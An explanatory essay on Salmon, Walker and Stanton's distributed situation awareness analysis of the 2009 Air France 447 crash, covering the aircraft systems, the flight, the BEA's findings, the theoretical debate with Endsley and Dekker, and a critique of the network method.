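# The distributed situation awareness analysis of the Air France 447 crash by Salmon, Walker and Stanton

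## The crash of Air France 447 and the official account of it

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic Ocean on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure?* (2016), Salmon, Walker and Stanton argued that the whole sociotechnical system of aircrew, cockpit and aircraft systems lost situation awareness, not just the pilots. Situation awareness is, roughly, knowing what is going on around one well enough to act.

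All three authors work in human factors, the study of how people and equipment function together. Paul Salmon directed a research centre on the subject at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, Guy Walker taught at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, and Neville Stanton held a chair at the University of Southampton. They did not investigate the crash themselves. Their main source was the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), the French civil aviation accident investigation authority. Where the two accounts differ, the official one carries more weight because its investigators had the flight recorders. For example, the paper dates the crash to 31 May, the day the aircraft took off, rather than 1 June.

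### The equipment

An airliner calculates its airspeed from the difference between the total pressure of the oncoming air and the static pressure around the aircraft. Pitot tubes, small probes on the aircraft's skin, measure the total pressure, and other sensors measure the static pressure. The Airbus A330 has three Pitot tubes, which feed three independent speed calculations. Heaters and drain holes keep the tubes clear, but at high altitude a cloud can hold so many ice crystals that they build up inside a tube faster than the heater can melt them, with nothing visible on the outside. Having three independent systems protects well against one faulty tube, but poorly against a cloud that blocks all three. When a tube is blocked, the measured total pressure falls towards the static pressure and the indicated speed drops sharply. In a worked example from the BEA, an A330 flying at 272 knots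 shows 97 knots and an altitude about 300 feet too low. The blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

The autopilot and the autothrust, which sets engine power, disconnect when the airspeed readings stop agreeing. The flight directors, crossbars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer, also disappear. The crossbars return automatically once two readings agree again, but a pilot has to re-engage the autopilot and autothrust by hand.

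The A330 is also fly-by-wire, meaning that computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into positions for the control surfaces. In "normal law", the usual set of rules, the computers cap the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The cap is below the angle at which the wing stalls, or loses lift, so the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the measured speeds become unreliable, the computers change to "alternate law", which has no such cap. The aircraft still has a stall warning, a synthetic voice calling "stall, stall" followed by a cricket sound, but the pilot has to act on it. In the version of alternate law that Flight 447 entered, the stick also controlled roll more directly than pilots were used to, while pitch felt much the same.

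The ECAM, a central display, lists faults by priority and shows pilots the procedure for most of them. Unreliable airspeed was an exception, so the crew had to recognise it themselves and recall the response, which was to switch off the automatic systems and hold a known combination of pitch and thrust. Each pilot has his own sidestick and cannot easily see what the other is doing with his.

### The flight

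Three pilots were on board so that they could take turns to rest. *Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012), which retells the official findings for the magazine *AeroSafety World*, lists their experience. The captain was 58 and had 10,988 flying hours. The co-pilot in the right seat, who was at the controls as the pilot flying, was 32 and had 2,936 hours. The second co-pilot was 37 and had 6,547 hours. He had the most experience of the three on the A330, with 4,479 hours.

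The route crossed the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms near the equator. The pilot flying was uneasy about it and suggested several times that they climb out of the cloud, though the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher. The captain gave him no clear answer. At 02:01:58 (all times are UTC) the captain left the cockpit to rest. He had only implied which co-pilot would stand in for him, and he left no instructions for the crossing. The second co-pilot, now in the left seat as pilot not flying, turned up the gain on the weather radar and at about 02:08 suggested going left a little. The crew, flying at 35,000 feet, turned 12 degrees, slowed to about Mach 0.80 and switched on the engine de-icing.

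At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, and the flight controls changed to alternate law. "I have the controls," said the pilot flying. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft had begun to roll right, and he countered by moving the stick almost from stop to stop while also pulling it back. Within about ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up, and the aircraft went on to climb at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At that height it could climb so fast only by losing speed. The BEA later simulated the same moments without pilot inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually, with hardly any change in pitch or altitude.

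The crew quickly noticed the loss of airspeed readings. At 02:10:16 the pilot not flying said "we've lost the speeds" and then mentioned alternate law. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The pilot not flying read out ECAM messages in no particular order, noticed the climb, and told the pilot flying several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 02:10:36 the left speed display, which had been wrong for 29 seconds, was correct again and showed 223 knots. A little later the pitch had decreased to about 6 degrees and the roll was under control.

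Then, at 02:10:51, the stall warning started, and it sounded for 54 seconds without a break. The pilot flying pushed the thrust levers to take-off power and went on raising the nose. As Lacagnina notes, pilots typically learn to react to a stall warning in this way at low altitude; here only lowering the nose could have helped. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, with pitch and angle of attack both at 16 degrees, and began to fall. At 02:11:37 the pilot not flying took over the controls. The pilot flying took them back almost at once and did not say so. (The timeline given by Salmon and colleagues has the first of these events but not the second.)

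When the captain returned at about 02:11:42, the aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at some 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. None of the three identified the stall. Salmon and colleagues, who also used a translation of the cockpit voice recording, report that the pilot flying told the captain at 02:13:40 that he had been holding the stick back the whole time, and that the pilot not flying then pushed the nose down. The flight data show both pilots moving their sticks simultaneously at about this point, and the pilot flying gave up the controls. The recordings end at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with the nose still 16 degrees up. Search teams did not find the wreckage until April 2011, at a depth of 3,900 metres, and raised the recorders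 the next month.

### Why the stall warning stopped

The stall warning sounds when the measured angle of attack passes a threshold. The sensors that measure this angle need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. To prevent false alarms, the designers added a rule that if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound.

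In the fully developed stall, with the nose high and the aircraft dropping almost flat, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the stall warning stopped, although the angle of attack was far beyond the threshold. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the speeds rose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Raising the nose stopped it. The warning restarted ten times after 02:11:45, and the BEA found that on at least two occasions the pilot flying responded by pulling the nose up.

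The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it began to switch on and off, and by then recovery was probably impossible. The on-off pattern therefore explains less about the crew's failure to recover than about the confusion of the captain, who entered the cockpit just as the warning stopped.

A separate problem had already disrupted the first stall warnings, in the seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The warning threshold depends on the Mach number, and the blocked tubes produced falsely low Mach numbers, which probably raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. The warning should have lasted several seconds, but it sounded twice for less than a second each time. The pilot not flying asked, "What is that?"

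### What the BEA concluded

The BEA investigates in order to improve safety, and its inquiries "are not intended to apportion blame or liability". Any court proceedings run separately. Its conclusions come in two halves, the first of which is a sequence of six events:

1. The measured airspeeds disagreed for a time, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot tubes, and the autopilot disconnected and alternate law took over.
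2. Inappropriate control inputs destabilised the flight path.
3. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it.
4. The pilot not flying noticed the deviation late, and the pilot flying did not correct it enough.
5. The crew did not recognise the approaching stall or react to it at once.
6. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and so never made the inputs that might have ended it.

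Five of the six events concern something the crew did or failed to do. On their own, they suggest pilot error, and Salmon and colleagues read the report as placing significant emphasis on the aircrew's inability to understand the situation. However, the second half gives factors that explain these events, and much less of it is about this particular crew.

Training was one factor. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their simulator session on lost airspeed had included no ECAM messages, but many appeared on the night of the crash. They had experienced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet and when they expected the warning.

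The displays could also mislead the crew. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the ECAM listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. It also showed a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the danger. The flight director crossbars came back in a mode that commanded a climb. When the long stall warning began, they were indicating that the nose should be slightly higher, and another alarm, the altitude alert, had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds.

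The BEA offered several possible reasons why the crew did not heed the stall warning. They may not have recognised the sound, or the early warnings, which were cut short, may have made it seem false. No visual signal confirmed the warning. Pilots had learned to associate buffet, the shaking that comes before a stall, with excessive speed as well as with stalls, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. A pilot who had not taken in the change to alternate law might also have believed that the aircraft could not stall.

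Cooperation between the two co-pilots broke down as well. The autopilot's disconnection startled them, and neither told the other what he was trying to do. The less experienced co-pilot was nominally in charge, but the other increasingly led. Airlines had no required training for a crew of two co-pilots without their captain.

The last factor was the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. The BEA studied 13 cases in which other A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure for this. Those flights ended safely, so the airline, Airbus and the regulators regarded the risk as under control and concentrated on better Pitot tubes. The first aircraft received the new model on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

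This comparison is probably the most useful evidence in the report for deciding how much was peculiar to the crew of Flight 447. Missing the procedure and doubting the stall warning were normal among other crews too. But apart from deliberate descents, the other crews stayed within about a thousand feet of their altitude, and this one did not. The BEA thought the first sharp pull on the stick was fairly easy to understand as a startled reaction. It had only hypotheses for why the pilot flying kept pulling, including that his attention was fixed on the roll or the ECAM, and that he was half-consciously trying to carry out the climb he had wanted all along.

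The investigators made 41 recommendations to aviation authorities. Many deal with flight recorders and with search and rescue. Those about the cockpit include:

- considering an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots can read directly
- studying a dedicated warning for the kind of fault that the computers had detected
- reviewing the flight directors' automatic return and the stall warning's behaviour at very low speeds
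- training pilots in stall recovery at high altitude, and in handling surprise

Air France had replaced the old model of Pitot tube across its fleet by 11 June 2009. It later changed its rules so that the captain names a stand-in, who sits in the left seat as the monitoring pilot.

Before the crash, a total loss of airspeed information had been classed for certification as a "major" failure, on the assumption that crews would diagnose it quickly and manage it. The BEA concluded that these assumptions had not held in the accident. The European Aviation Safety Agency kept the classification, which its test pilots confirmed after trying the failure again in an Airbus simulator.

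## Situation awareness as something a whole system has

Most of the BEA's six events concern something the crew did not notice, connect or diagnose. Human factors researchers often call this a loss of situation awareness. That label may explain an accident or only redescribe it, depending on what situation awareness is and who or what can have it.

### Awareness in one person's mind

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American human factors researcher. In 1988 she defined it as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do in the near future. These became the three levels of a model she published in 1995. In *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, Stanton, Salmon and Walker describe this model as the most cited work on the subject.

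At level 1 a person takes in the relevant facts, at level 2 they work out what those facts mean for the task, and at level 3 they use both, together with experience, to forecast what will happen next. When the captain of Flight 447 returned to the cockpit, the displays showed a high nose and a rapidly falling altitude. Comprehension (level 2) would have meant recognising a stall, and projection (level 3) would have meant seeing that the aircraft would keep falling until someone lowered the nose.

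All of this happens in one person's mind, but Endsley's model includes interface design, complexity and automation among the things that affect what that person perceives.

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues point out in *State-of-Science* that an account like this also invites analysts to compare a person's awareness with the "ground truth" of the situation and judge it good or bad by the difference. After a crash, the flight recorders supply much of the ground truth, and analysts nearly always find a difference.

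Researchers have counted such differences as causes of accidents. According to *Situation Awareness and Team Performance*, Hartel, Smith and Prince reviewed more than 200 aviation mishaps and found that a lack of situation awareness was the leading causal factor. *A systemic perspective of situation awareness*, an analysis of a mid-air collision over Germany in 2002, cites a study of major airlines' accidents in which problems with situation awareness could account for 88 per cent of those involving human error. Figures this high deserve some suspicion, because almost any human error can be described afterwards as somebody not knowing something. They may reflect how broad the category is more than how accidents happen.

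### Awareness spread across people and equipment

Salmon, Walker and Stanton prefer the alternative that goes back to Edwin Hutchins, who developed the idea of distributed cognition in the 1990s. On this view, people think with the help of other people and tools, so a study of thinking has to include these too. One of his examples was an airliner preparing to land. The crew look up the speeds they will need and mark them with small movable markers on the rim of the airspeed dial. They then don't have to remember the numbers, because they can see at a glance where the needle is relative to the markers. Hutchins described this as the cockpit remembering its speeds.

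Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, including Salmon and Walker, extended the idea to situation awareness in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006). Their main case was a simulated operations room of a Royal Navy frigate under threat from aircraft, ships and submarines. Their simplest example is a chemical leak. A handheld analyser senses the gas, compares the level with a threshold and indicates a hazard. The fire-fighter holding it reads the meter, understands that he is at risk and decides to leave. The incident commander sees him pause in a doorway and, without reading the meter or hearing from him, infers that the whole crew is in danger and orders everyone back to the vehicles.

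This example illustrates most of the theory of distributed situation awareness (DSA). The analyser, the fire-fighter and the commander are agents, and each has its own view of the same scene, shaped by its goal. A pause in a doorway can convey information, just as speech can. One agent can also make up for what another has missed. Stanton and his co-authors defined situation awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". In their theory, it is an emergent property that arises from the interactions between agents, and no single agent has all of it.

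The agents therefore do not need the same awareness. The commander, for example, does not need to know the exact gas level. Their different pieces of awareness must be compatible, so that each agent can do its own job and the jobs fit together. Stanton and colleagues thought that aiming for shared awareness could even direct attention to the wrong parts of a task. They also deliberately left differences between individuals out of the theory because they thought other theories dealt with those well.

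Transactions link the agents in such a system. In the Air France paper, Salmon and colleagues define a transaction as an exchange of situation awareness between agents, which is more than communicating information because it includes the effect on the receiver. Each agent combines what it receives with what it already has, acts on the result and passes something on, and the meaning can change at each step.

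Their example is airspeed, which the pilot flying and the pilot not flying may rightly use and interpret differently. The paper does not spell out the two uses, but the roles suggest them. The pilot flying needs the speed to choose a pitch and a thrust setting, while the pilot not flying compares it with the other displays and with what it ought to be at that point, so that he can call out a deviation. Both read the same number, and neither needs the other's interpretation. If one of them asks for the speed, the question gives the other a clue about what his colleague is working on.

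The example works well for a normal flight. When things go wrong, it is less clear how to tell compatible differences in awareness from dangerous ones without looking at the outcome. All three pilots of Flight 447 needed to know that the aircraft had stalled.

The definition of a transaction causes another difficulty. Salmon, Walker and Stanton present DSA as having the advantage that an analyst can study exchanges without knowing what anyone is thinking. But if a transaction includes how the receiver interprets the information, the analyst needs to know that too. The cockpit recording establishes that the pilot not flying said "we've lost the speeds", but not what the pilot flying understood by it.

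### Dekker's circle and the reply

In 2015 Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, criticized the use of "loss of situation awareness" as a cause. He wrote in a magazine article that the phrase "explains nothing", because it only describes the gap between what we know now and what the pilot knew then. He also thought the reasoning was circular, and borrowed an illustration that his colleague John Flach had written some twenty years earlier: the pilot lost situation awareness because he was complacent, and we know he was complacent because he lost situation awareness.

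Dekker's concern was partly moral, since courts and coroners had adopted the term. He cites a finding that the crew of an American fighter jet had lost "situational awareness" when they dropped a bomb while looking at the wrong village. He also imagined a lawyer cross-examining a doctor. The doctor agrees that good treatment requires accurate situation awareness, then admits to not having known that a patient had reacted badly to a combination of drugs eighteen years before, in another state, which is enough for the lawyer to make the case against the doctor.

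Salmon, Walker and Stanton replied to Dekker in the same issue of the journal with *Broken components versus broken systems*. They agreed with nearly all of his criticism, but thought he had mistaken one theory of situation awareness for the concept itself. If awareness belongs to the system, no individual can lose it alone, and investigators should ask why the system lost it instead of who did.

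Their main example is a level-crossing accident near Kerang in Victoria, Australia, in June 2007. A loaded semi-trailer kept driving towards the crossing as a passenger train approached. The collision killed 11 passengers and injured 15 other people, including the truck driver. The official investigator concluded that the train and its crew, the truck, the road and rail infrastructure and the warning devices had not contributed to the accident, and that "for reasons not determined" the driver had not responded adequately to the warnings. Prosecutors charged him with offences including culpable driving causing death, but a jury acquitted him.

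Salmon and colleagues went back to the investigation report and found several other contributors:

- Nobody had passed on information about earlier near misses at the crossing across the system.
- The risk assessment tool gave the crossing a result that did not cause enough concern, which delayed its upgrade to full boom barriers, and limited budgets made the delay worse.
- Physical features of the site hid the approaching train.
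- The driver had used the route once a week for seven years without meeting a train. He checked the flashing lights and did not perceive them as flashing.

This list is much more informative than "for reasons not determined". An investigator could check each item without first assuming that anybody lost awareness, and each identifies something that somebody could change. The list alone does not settle whether the authors are right to conclude that the fault was the system's and not the driver's. They also sharply criticise the railway for adding boom gates, brighter lights and rumble strips afterwards, which they regard as an attempt to fix the driver with yet more warning devices. This seems a little unfair regarding the gates, since their own list of what had gone wrong includes the missing barriers.

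Salmon, Walker and Stanton's reply is weaker where it tries to replace the circular argument directly. They explain the system's loss of awareness by saying that awareness is emergent in systems that combine people and technology, and they support the claim that it is emergent by saying that it does not reduce to individual cognition.

 

Emergence cannot explain the loss, because it was as much a feature of the system before the loss as after it. It was also a feature of the 13 earlier flights that lost their airspeed readings and ended safely. The second answer adds little to the first, since "emergent" already means, roughly, not reducible to the parts. The reasoning is still close to circular, although, unlike the circular reasoning Dekker attacked, it blames nobody. The explanation at Kerang comes from the particular exchanges that failed. Salmon and colleagues handle this point better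 in the Air France paper, where they tell investigators to look for transactions that were inadequate, or that the system needed and did not get.

### Whether a display can be aware of anything

Endsley (2015) reviewed the criticisms of her model and judged that they rested on misunderstandings. She also examined rival models, including DSA, and rejected the idea that equipment can be aware, arguing that an inanimate object has no awareness of its situation "or of anything else". In her view, Salmon and his colleagues had confused situation awareness with its sources, such as displays and computers. She held that a display could be aware only if it were an independent decision-maker.

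Endsley also had a practical objection. If awareness can be anywhere in a system, it seems to be enough for the necessary information to exist somewhere, even if the decision-maker never receives it. By her definition, information that the decision-maker does not know about is not situation awareness.

Stanton, Salmon and Walker replied to Mica Endsley in *Let the reader decide* (2015). Salmon and colleagues summarise the position in the Air France paper by saying that a system has a network of information, that different agents hold different pieces of it, and that tasks activate different parts from moment to moment. They compare this to a hive mind. In their view, it does not matter whether a human or a machine holds a given piece, as long as the right information is active and reaches the right agent at the right time.

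That last condition deals with the practical objection, because it excludes information that sits unused in a computer. The objection about inanimate objects remains, because Endsley could agree that a machine holds information and passes it on, and still not call the machine aware.

Salmon, Walker and Stanton move between two claims. The strong one is that systems, and even instruments, are themselves aware. The modest one is that information has to reach the agent that needs it, in a form the agent can use. In their reply to Dekker, they rewrote his courtroom scene so that the doctor could defend himself. The doctor now says that the system may have been aware of the patient's history, but that the information never got to him. On the strong claim, the system was perhaps aware and yet had also lost awareness. The modest claim avoids this difficulty, because it describes the case as one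 where the hospital had the information and the doctor did not get it.

On Flight 447, the computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the ECAM did not display this. It is much easier to agree that the pilots needed this information and that it was available on board than to settle whether the aircraft was therefore aware of the fault.

Stanton and colleagues have described awareness in equipment differently over time. In 2006 they attributed awareness to equipment "at least in the sense" that it holds relevant information, which is close to the modest claim. In the draft of their later review, they wrote that non-human agents also have to be aware of their situation to function, or at least to help humans do so. In the version published in 2017, they wrote instead that these agents track or represent the situation. They also acknowledged there that awareness in technology is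 "particularly controversial", but still described the cockpit systems of Flight 447 as unaware of the airspeed.

The 2017 review is also more conciliatory about the choice of model. Its authors include Eduardo Salas and Peter Hancock, who had worked on team and individual models, and they recommend choosing a model to suit the problem. They say researchers could study Flight 447 at the level of the individual, the team or the system. A year earlier, Salmon and colleagues had argued that, after an accident, situation awareness is meaningful only from a systems perspective.

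### The state of the dispute

Recent reviews have not settled the debate. Teichmann, Kaugerand and colleagues (2025), in *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research*, found no agreement on whether situation awareness is something an individual possesses or something that emerges in a system. They called Endsley's model by far the most widespread, and *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, from April 2026, also calls it the dominant framework. But *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of reviews from January 2026, describes situation awareness as theoretically challenged and still without a universally accepted operational definition.

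The two camps are fairly close on compatible awareness. A March 2026 review, *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice*, argues that clinicians with the same information are unlikely to understand a situation in the same way, because their experience and roles differ. It also notes that Endsley and Wright distinguish complementary awareness from shared awareness.

System-level accounts have gained ground in some fields. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, reviewed 51 publications and found a shift from static models of individuals towards models based on interaction. Josten accepts that team members need compatible rather than identical knowledge, and counts tools as active parts of a cognitive system. But he says that interfaces and artefacts "are not themselves" team situation awareness; they are conditions that support or constrain it. He therefore accepts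 the modest claim but not the strong one. He also sets a stricter standard of evidence than DSA analyses do, counting communication as evidence of team cognition only if the data show that another agent took up the information and that it changed the team's understanding or coordination.

Some writers who have adopted the term DSA use it in a different sense. *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience* (2025) presents DSA as an extension of Endsley's model to many agencies and their equipment. It treats awareness as distributed only when the agencies' separate knowledge comes together in a collective model. This is closer to shared awareness, which Stanton and his co-authors contrasted with their own theory in 2006.

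## The analysis of the flight, phase by phase

Salmon and colleagues applied the theory to Flight 447 by turning the official account of the flight into diagrams they call situation awareness networks. A network consists of concepts, such as airspeed or ice, and the links between them. In their introductory example, a pilot flies a plane, the plane has an airspeed and an airspeed indicator, the indicator shows the airspeed, and the pilot checks the indicator and so knows the airspeed. For an accident, the analyst draws one network for each phase to show what the whole system was aware of at that stage.

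### From the official report to a network

The analysts worked from pages 167 to 182 of the BEA report, which recount the flight in order, and from a translation of the cockpit voice recording. They divided the flight into three phases. The first runs from the entry into the intertropical convergence zone to the autopilot's disconnection, the second from then to the captain's return, and the third from his return to the impact.

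To build a network, an analyst reads the text and picks out concepts and the relationships between them. For example, the BEA writes that the pilot flying brought up the convergence zone, turbulence and the choice of flight level when he briefed the co-pilot who was relieving the captain. The analysts took four concepts from this sentence (briefing, convergence zone, turbulence and flight level) and linked the briefing to each of the other three. These links show only that a subject came up, not what the pilot said about it or how his colleague interpreted it, although in the theory a transaction includes its effect on the receiver.

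Missing concepts are the new element in the method. The analysts looked for passages implying that the crew or the cockpit systems should have known something but did not, and treated these items as the "lost" parts of situation awareness. Their example comes from the BEA's discussion of the first, very short stall warnings, when the pilot not flying asked "What is that?" The BEA suggested that he thought the warning irrelevant because he was "not necessarily aware" of the large nose-up inputs, how close the aircraft was to its limits, and the change to alternate law. The analysts listed all three as missing concepts. This drops some of the BEA's caution, since the BEA wrote only that the question "seems to mean" that he considered the warning irrelevant, and the paper's quotation begins after those words.

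One analyst built all three networks. A second then joined to recode the report and refine the networks, and the two discussed each disagreement until they agreed. A third analyst independently built another set, which matched theirs on 91 per cent of the concepts in the networks and 75 per cent of the missing concepts. All three then met, resolved their differences and produced the final versions. They did not compare the links in their networks, but they report little disagreement about them when finishing the networks.

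The 75 per cent figure matters more than the 91 per cent, because the claim that the system lost awareness depends on the missing concepts. Salmon and colleagues accept that critics might find the figure low. They explain that they had never coded missing concepts before, and that a more detailed definition would help. All three analysts had extensive experience with DSA, so their agreement suggests that people who know the method read the report in similar ways, but we can infer little from it about whether an air accident investigator would have produced the same lists.

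### Before the autopilot disconnected

Most of the first network is ordinary flying: altitude, heading, fuel, the radar, the radio frequencies. It also includes the smell of ozone and St Elmo's fire, an electrical glow that the captain had noticed. Six concepts are missing:

- the pilot flying's concern about crossing the convergence zone
- a decision on his suggestion to climb
- instructions for the crossing
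- the two co-pilots' roles during the captain's rest
- the freezing of the Pitot tubes
- the loss of speed information

The first four exchanges concern the captain and his departure. The BEA criticises him on some of the same points but is more careful about the roles. It could not determine whether he had defined them while preparing the flight, and thought the arrangement was probably clear to those concerned because it followed the airline's operations manual. Salmon and colleagues nevertheless list the definition of roles as an exchange that did not take place.

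The BEA also found no deficiency in the handover that, if corrected, would have changed what happened later. It did think that the pilot flying was under more emotional strain for the rest of the flight because the captain had not answered his worries. It is fair to call these four items shortcomings, but there is little evidence that the crash depended on them.

The other two items involve the equipment. Nothing in the cockpit showed that the tubes had frozen, and the alarm that sounded was for the autopilot's disconnection, not for the speed problem that caused it. But the BEA dates the first disturbance in the speeds to about 02:10:04, a second before the disconnection, so for almost all of this phase there was no loss of speed information to know about. The pilots could have discussed the risk of losing it. They had access to information about earlier incidents, though the BEA thought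 it was not enough to make crews plan for blocked tubes.

Salmon and colleagues attach most importance to a transaction that did take place. The frozen pitot tubes sent false airspeeds to the cockpit systems, which led to the autopilot's disconnection. On their reading, the trouble therefore began with a failure between pieces of equipment, with no human involved.

### The next 97 seconds

The second network is larger and more complex than the first. Salmon and colleagues take this as a sign that the situation was complex and that the crew seemingly had too much information to deal with. They are probably right about the overload, since the BEA describes it directly, but the size of the network is poor evidence for it. A longer text tends to produce a larger network, and the BEA spends about ten pages on these 97 seconds, about four on everything before them, and less than a page on the period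 after the captain's return. The voice recording may have offset this imbalance a little.

One group of missing concepts concerns the sidesticks. The pilot not flying did not know what inputs his colleague was making or what he was trying to achieve. His colleague never told him, and he could not easily see the other stick. Salmon and colleagues therefore count the missing inputs as a failure to pass on information, both from one pilot to the other and from the equipment to a pilot. This is one of the better results of the method, because "poor communication" would have covered only the failure between the pilots. The pilot not flying did understand part of the situation. Before he knew what the inputs were, he worked out from the instruments that the aircraft was climbing and told the pilot flying to descend.

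The ECAM displayed neither the speed problem nor a procedure for it. The pilot not flying switched on the wing anti-icing after reading its messages, and the BEA thought he may have suspected severe icing. It also thought the crew may have seen each new symptom as another fault, and so imagined a far more complicated problem than a loss of airspeed readings.

Alternate law is both in the network and on the list of missing concepts. This is possible because information can be present in a system without reaching the agent that needs it. Salmon and colleagues present the ability to detect such cases as an advantage of the method, but the published diagram does not show who held the concept. They interpret the report as suggesting that "the pilots" were unaware of the change to alternate law. However, the pilot not flying read it aloud from the ECAM. According to the BEA, it was the pilot flying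 who may not have fully grasped the change or its implications during the long stall warning.

The list also includes the number of speed sources that had failed, but the BEA gives little basis for saying that the crew should have known this number. It says only that they did not specify it, and adds in a note that nobody can know whether they could have determined it.

The stall is missing because the crew never mentioned the stall warnings. Salmon and colleagues ask whether the pilots were ever aware of the stall, and repeat the BEA's suggestions that the crew were overloaded or thought they were flying too fast.

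Finally, air traffic control never received an alert. The aircraft had failed to establish a data connection with the control centre at Dakar in Senegal because its flight plan there contained an undetected format error. According to the BEA's simulation, a working connection would probably have alerted the controller once the aircraft had lost about 330 feet. A controller in Dakar could probably have done little for the crew in the few minutes they had. The alert might have helped the search more, since about six hours passed between the crew's next expected contact and the first formal message of concern.

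### After the captain returned

Salmon and colleagues write that by the third phase the system had degenerated into a series of warnings and attempts at diagnosis. The concepts missing from the network included the stall, the pilot flying's inputs and a diagnosis of the situation. According to the paper, these concepts eventually entered the network when the pilot flying told the captain that he had been holding the stick back the whole time.

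The analysis is right about the inputs, but its claims about the stall and the diagnosis go further than the evidence, because the BEA concluded that the crew never diagnosed the stall. The pilot not flying did push the nose down, but a pilot can do that to gain speed, or because he has just heard that the stick was back, without understanding that the wing has stalled.

This phase also has less bearing on the cause of the crash than the other two, since recovery was probably no longer possible by then. The captain had not seen the situation develop and would have had to question the co-pilots about the sequence of events, but the urgency and stress in the cockpit prevented this.

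### Four kinds of failed transaction

Salmon and colleagues used the three networks and earlier DSA studies to derive four ways a transaction can fail. They illustrated these with 15 examples from the flight.

| Kind | What goes wrong | A case from the flight | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The system needs an exchange, but no agent starts it | The ECAM does not give the reason for the autopilot's disconnection | 10 |
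| Inappropriate | An exchange takes place, but its content is wrong | The Pitot tubes send false airspeeds to the cockpit systems | 2 |
| Incomplete | The right exchange begins, but some of the information does not arrive | The captain does not get a full account of what has happened | 1 |
| Misunderstood | The receiver misinterprets the content | The pilots do not grasp what the stall warning means | 2 |

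Eight of the examples involve equipment and seven involve only people. Salmon and colleagues present these as examples and do not explain how they chose them. The stall warning appears twice, once for each of the last two phases, and a reader could easily divide or merge other entries. The counts are therefore not evidence that two thirds of the failures on Flight 447 were absent transactions, or that people and equipment failed about equally often.

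"Absent" is also a very wide category. Their definition includes exchanges that should have happened and did not, such as the captain leaving instructions for the crossing, as well as exchanges that would have helped but that nobody had built into the procedures or the equipment, such as an indication that the tubes had frozen. The captain could have given instructions that night, whereas a frozen-tube indicator is a proposal for a better cockpit. The proposal is sensible, but after any accident people can think of more information that would have been useful, so such a list has no obvious end.

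The same problem affects the missing concepts. An analyst who knows that the aircraft stalled can see that the crew needed to know about the angle of attack, the mode change and the sidestick, so "should have known" is a judgement made in hindsight. Listing missing concepts involves much the same comparison with the "ground truth" that Stanton, Salmon and others criticise in models of individual awareness, but it holds the whole system, not just the pilot, to that standard.

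The classification of the stall warning as "misunderstood" is the most questionable. It places the failure with the receiver, but the warning itself misled the crew in two of its three stages. The first warnings, which the false Mach numbers cut short, seem closer to an incomplete transaction. The long warning that followed fits the "misunderstood" label well. The silences after the captain's return conveyed something false, which makes them an inappropriate transaction under the table's definitions.

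Reclassifying these cases would help Salmon and colleagues' argument, because it would move part of the failure from the pilots to the equipment. But it also suggests that the boundaries between the four kinds of failure are loose. The ECAM's succession of messages is another doubtful case. Salmon and colleagues call it inappropriate, which by their definition means that the content was incorrect. The messages about the autopilot and alternate law were accurate, but the crew could not tell from them what had caused these failures. The agreement figures cover only the concepts, so there is no measure of whether two analysts would sort the same failures in the same way.

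### What the coded pages leave out

Salmon and colleagues describe pages 167 to 182 of the official report as its "Analysis" section, but that section continues to page 195. The pages they name contain only the accident scenario. The BEA discusses training, cockpit ergonomics, feedback from earlier incidents and oversight after page 182, so it is strange to stop there in an analysis meant to look beyond the crew. Salmon and colleagues must have read a little further, since their point about the air traffic control alert seems to come from page 194.

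The analysis omits a relevant difference between the A330 and conventional aircraft. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who wants to hold altitude as the speed falls has to pull back more and more on the stick, so he can feel that he is getting slow. The A330 in alternate law does not require this, and could even stall with nobody touching the stick. The BEA thought that the lack of this cue could have contributed to the pilot flying's failure to recognise the approaching stall (p. 187). In the theory's terms, this is an absent transaction between an aircraft and its pilot, and it is a better example than several in the table.

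The paper later discusses organisations as well. After some earlier events and accidents, an internal review at Air France had reported that pilots had weaknesses in understanding their situation when systems failed, and that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills. The state authority inspected about one in 4,000 of the airline's flights, compared with one in 1,000 for a small airline with five long-haul aircraft. The examples of failed transactions include none of this, because every agent in them is a person or a piece of equipment on board. Salmon and colleagues limit the system they analyse to one aircraft, although a much larger system trained the pilots and certified the aircraft.

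Salmon, Walker and Stanton acknowledge several limitations. Nobody involved in the investigation or the accident checked the networks, so they cannot be sure that these are complete or accurate, and they think the networks are probably snapshots of the system's awareness. They also mention the uncompared links and the 75 per cent agreement. They do not discuss one consequence of the first limitation. Because they took their material mainly from the BEA, the networks can rearrange the investigators' findings and show connections between them, but cannot independently confirm them.

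### Earlier and later versions of the method

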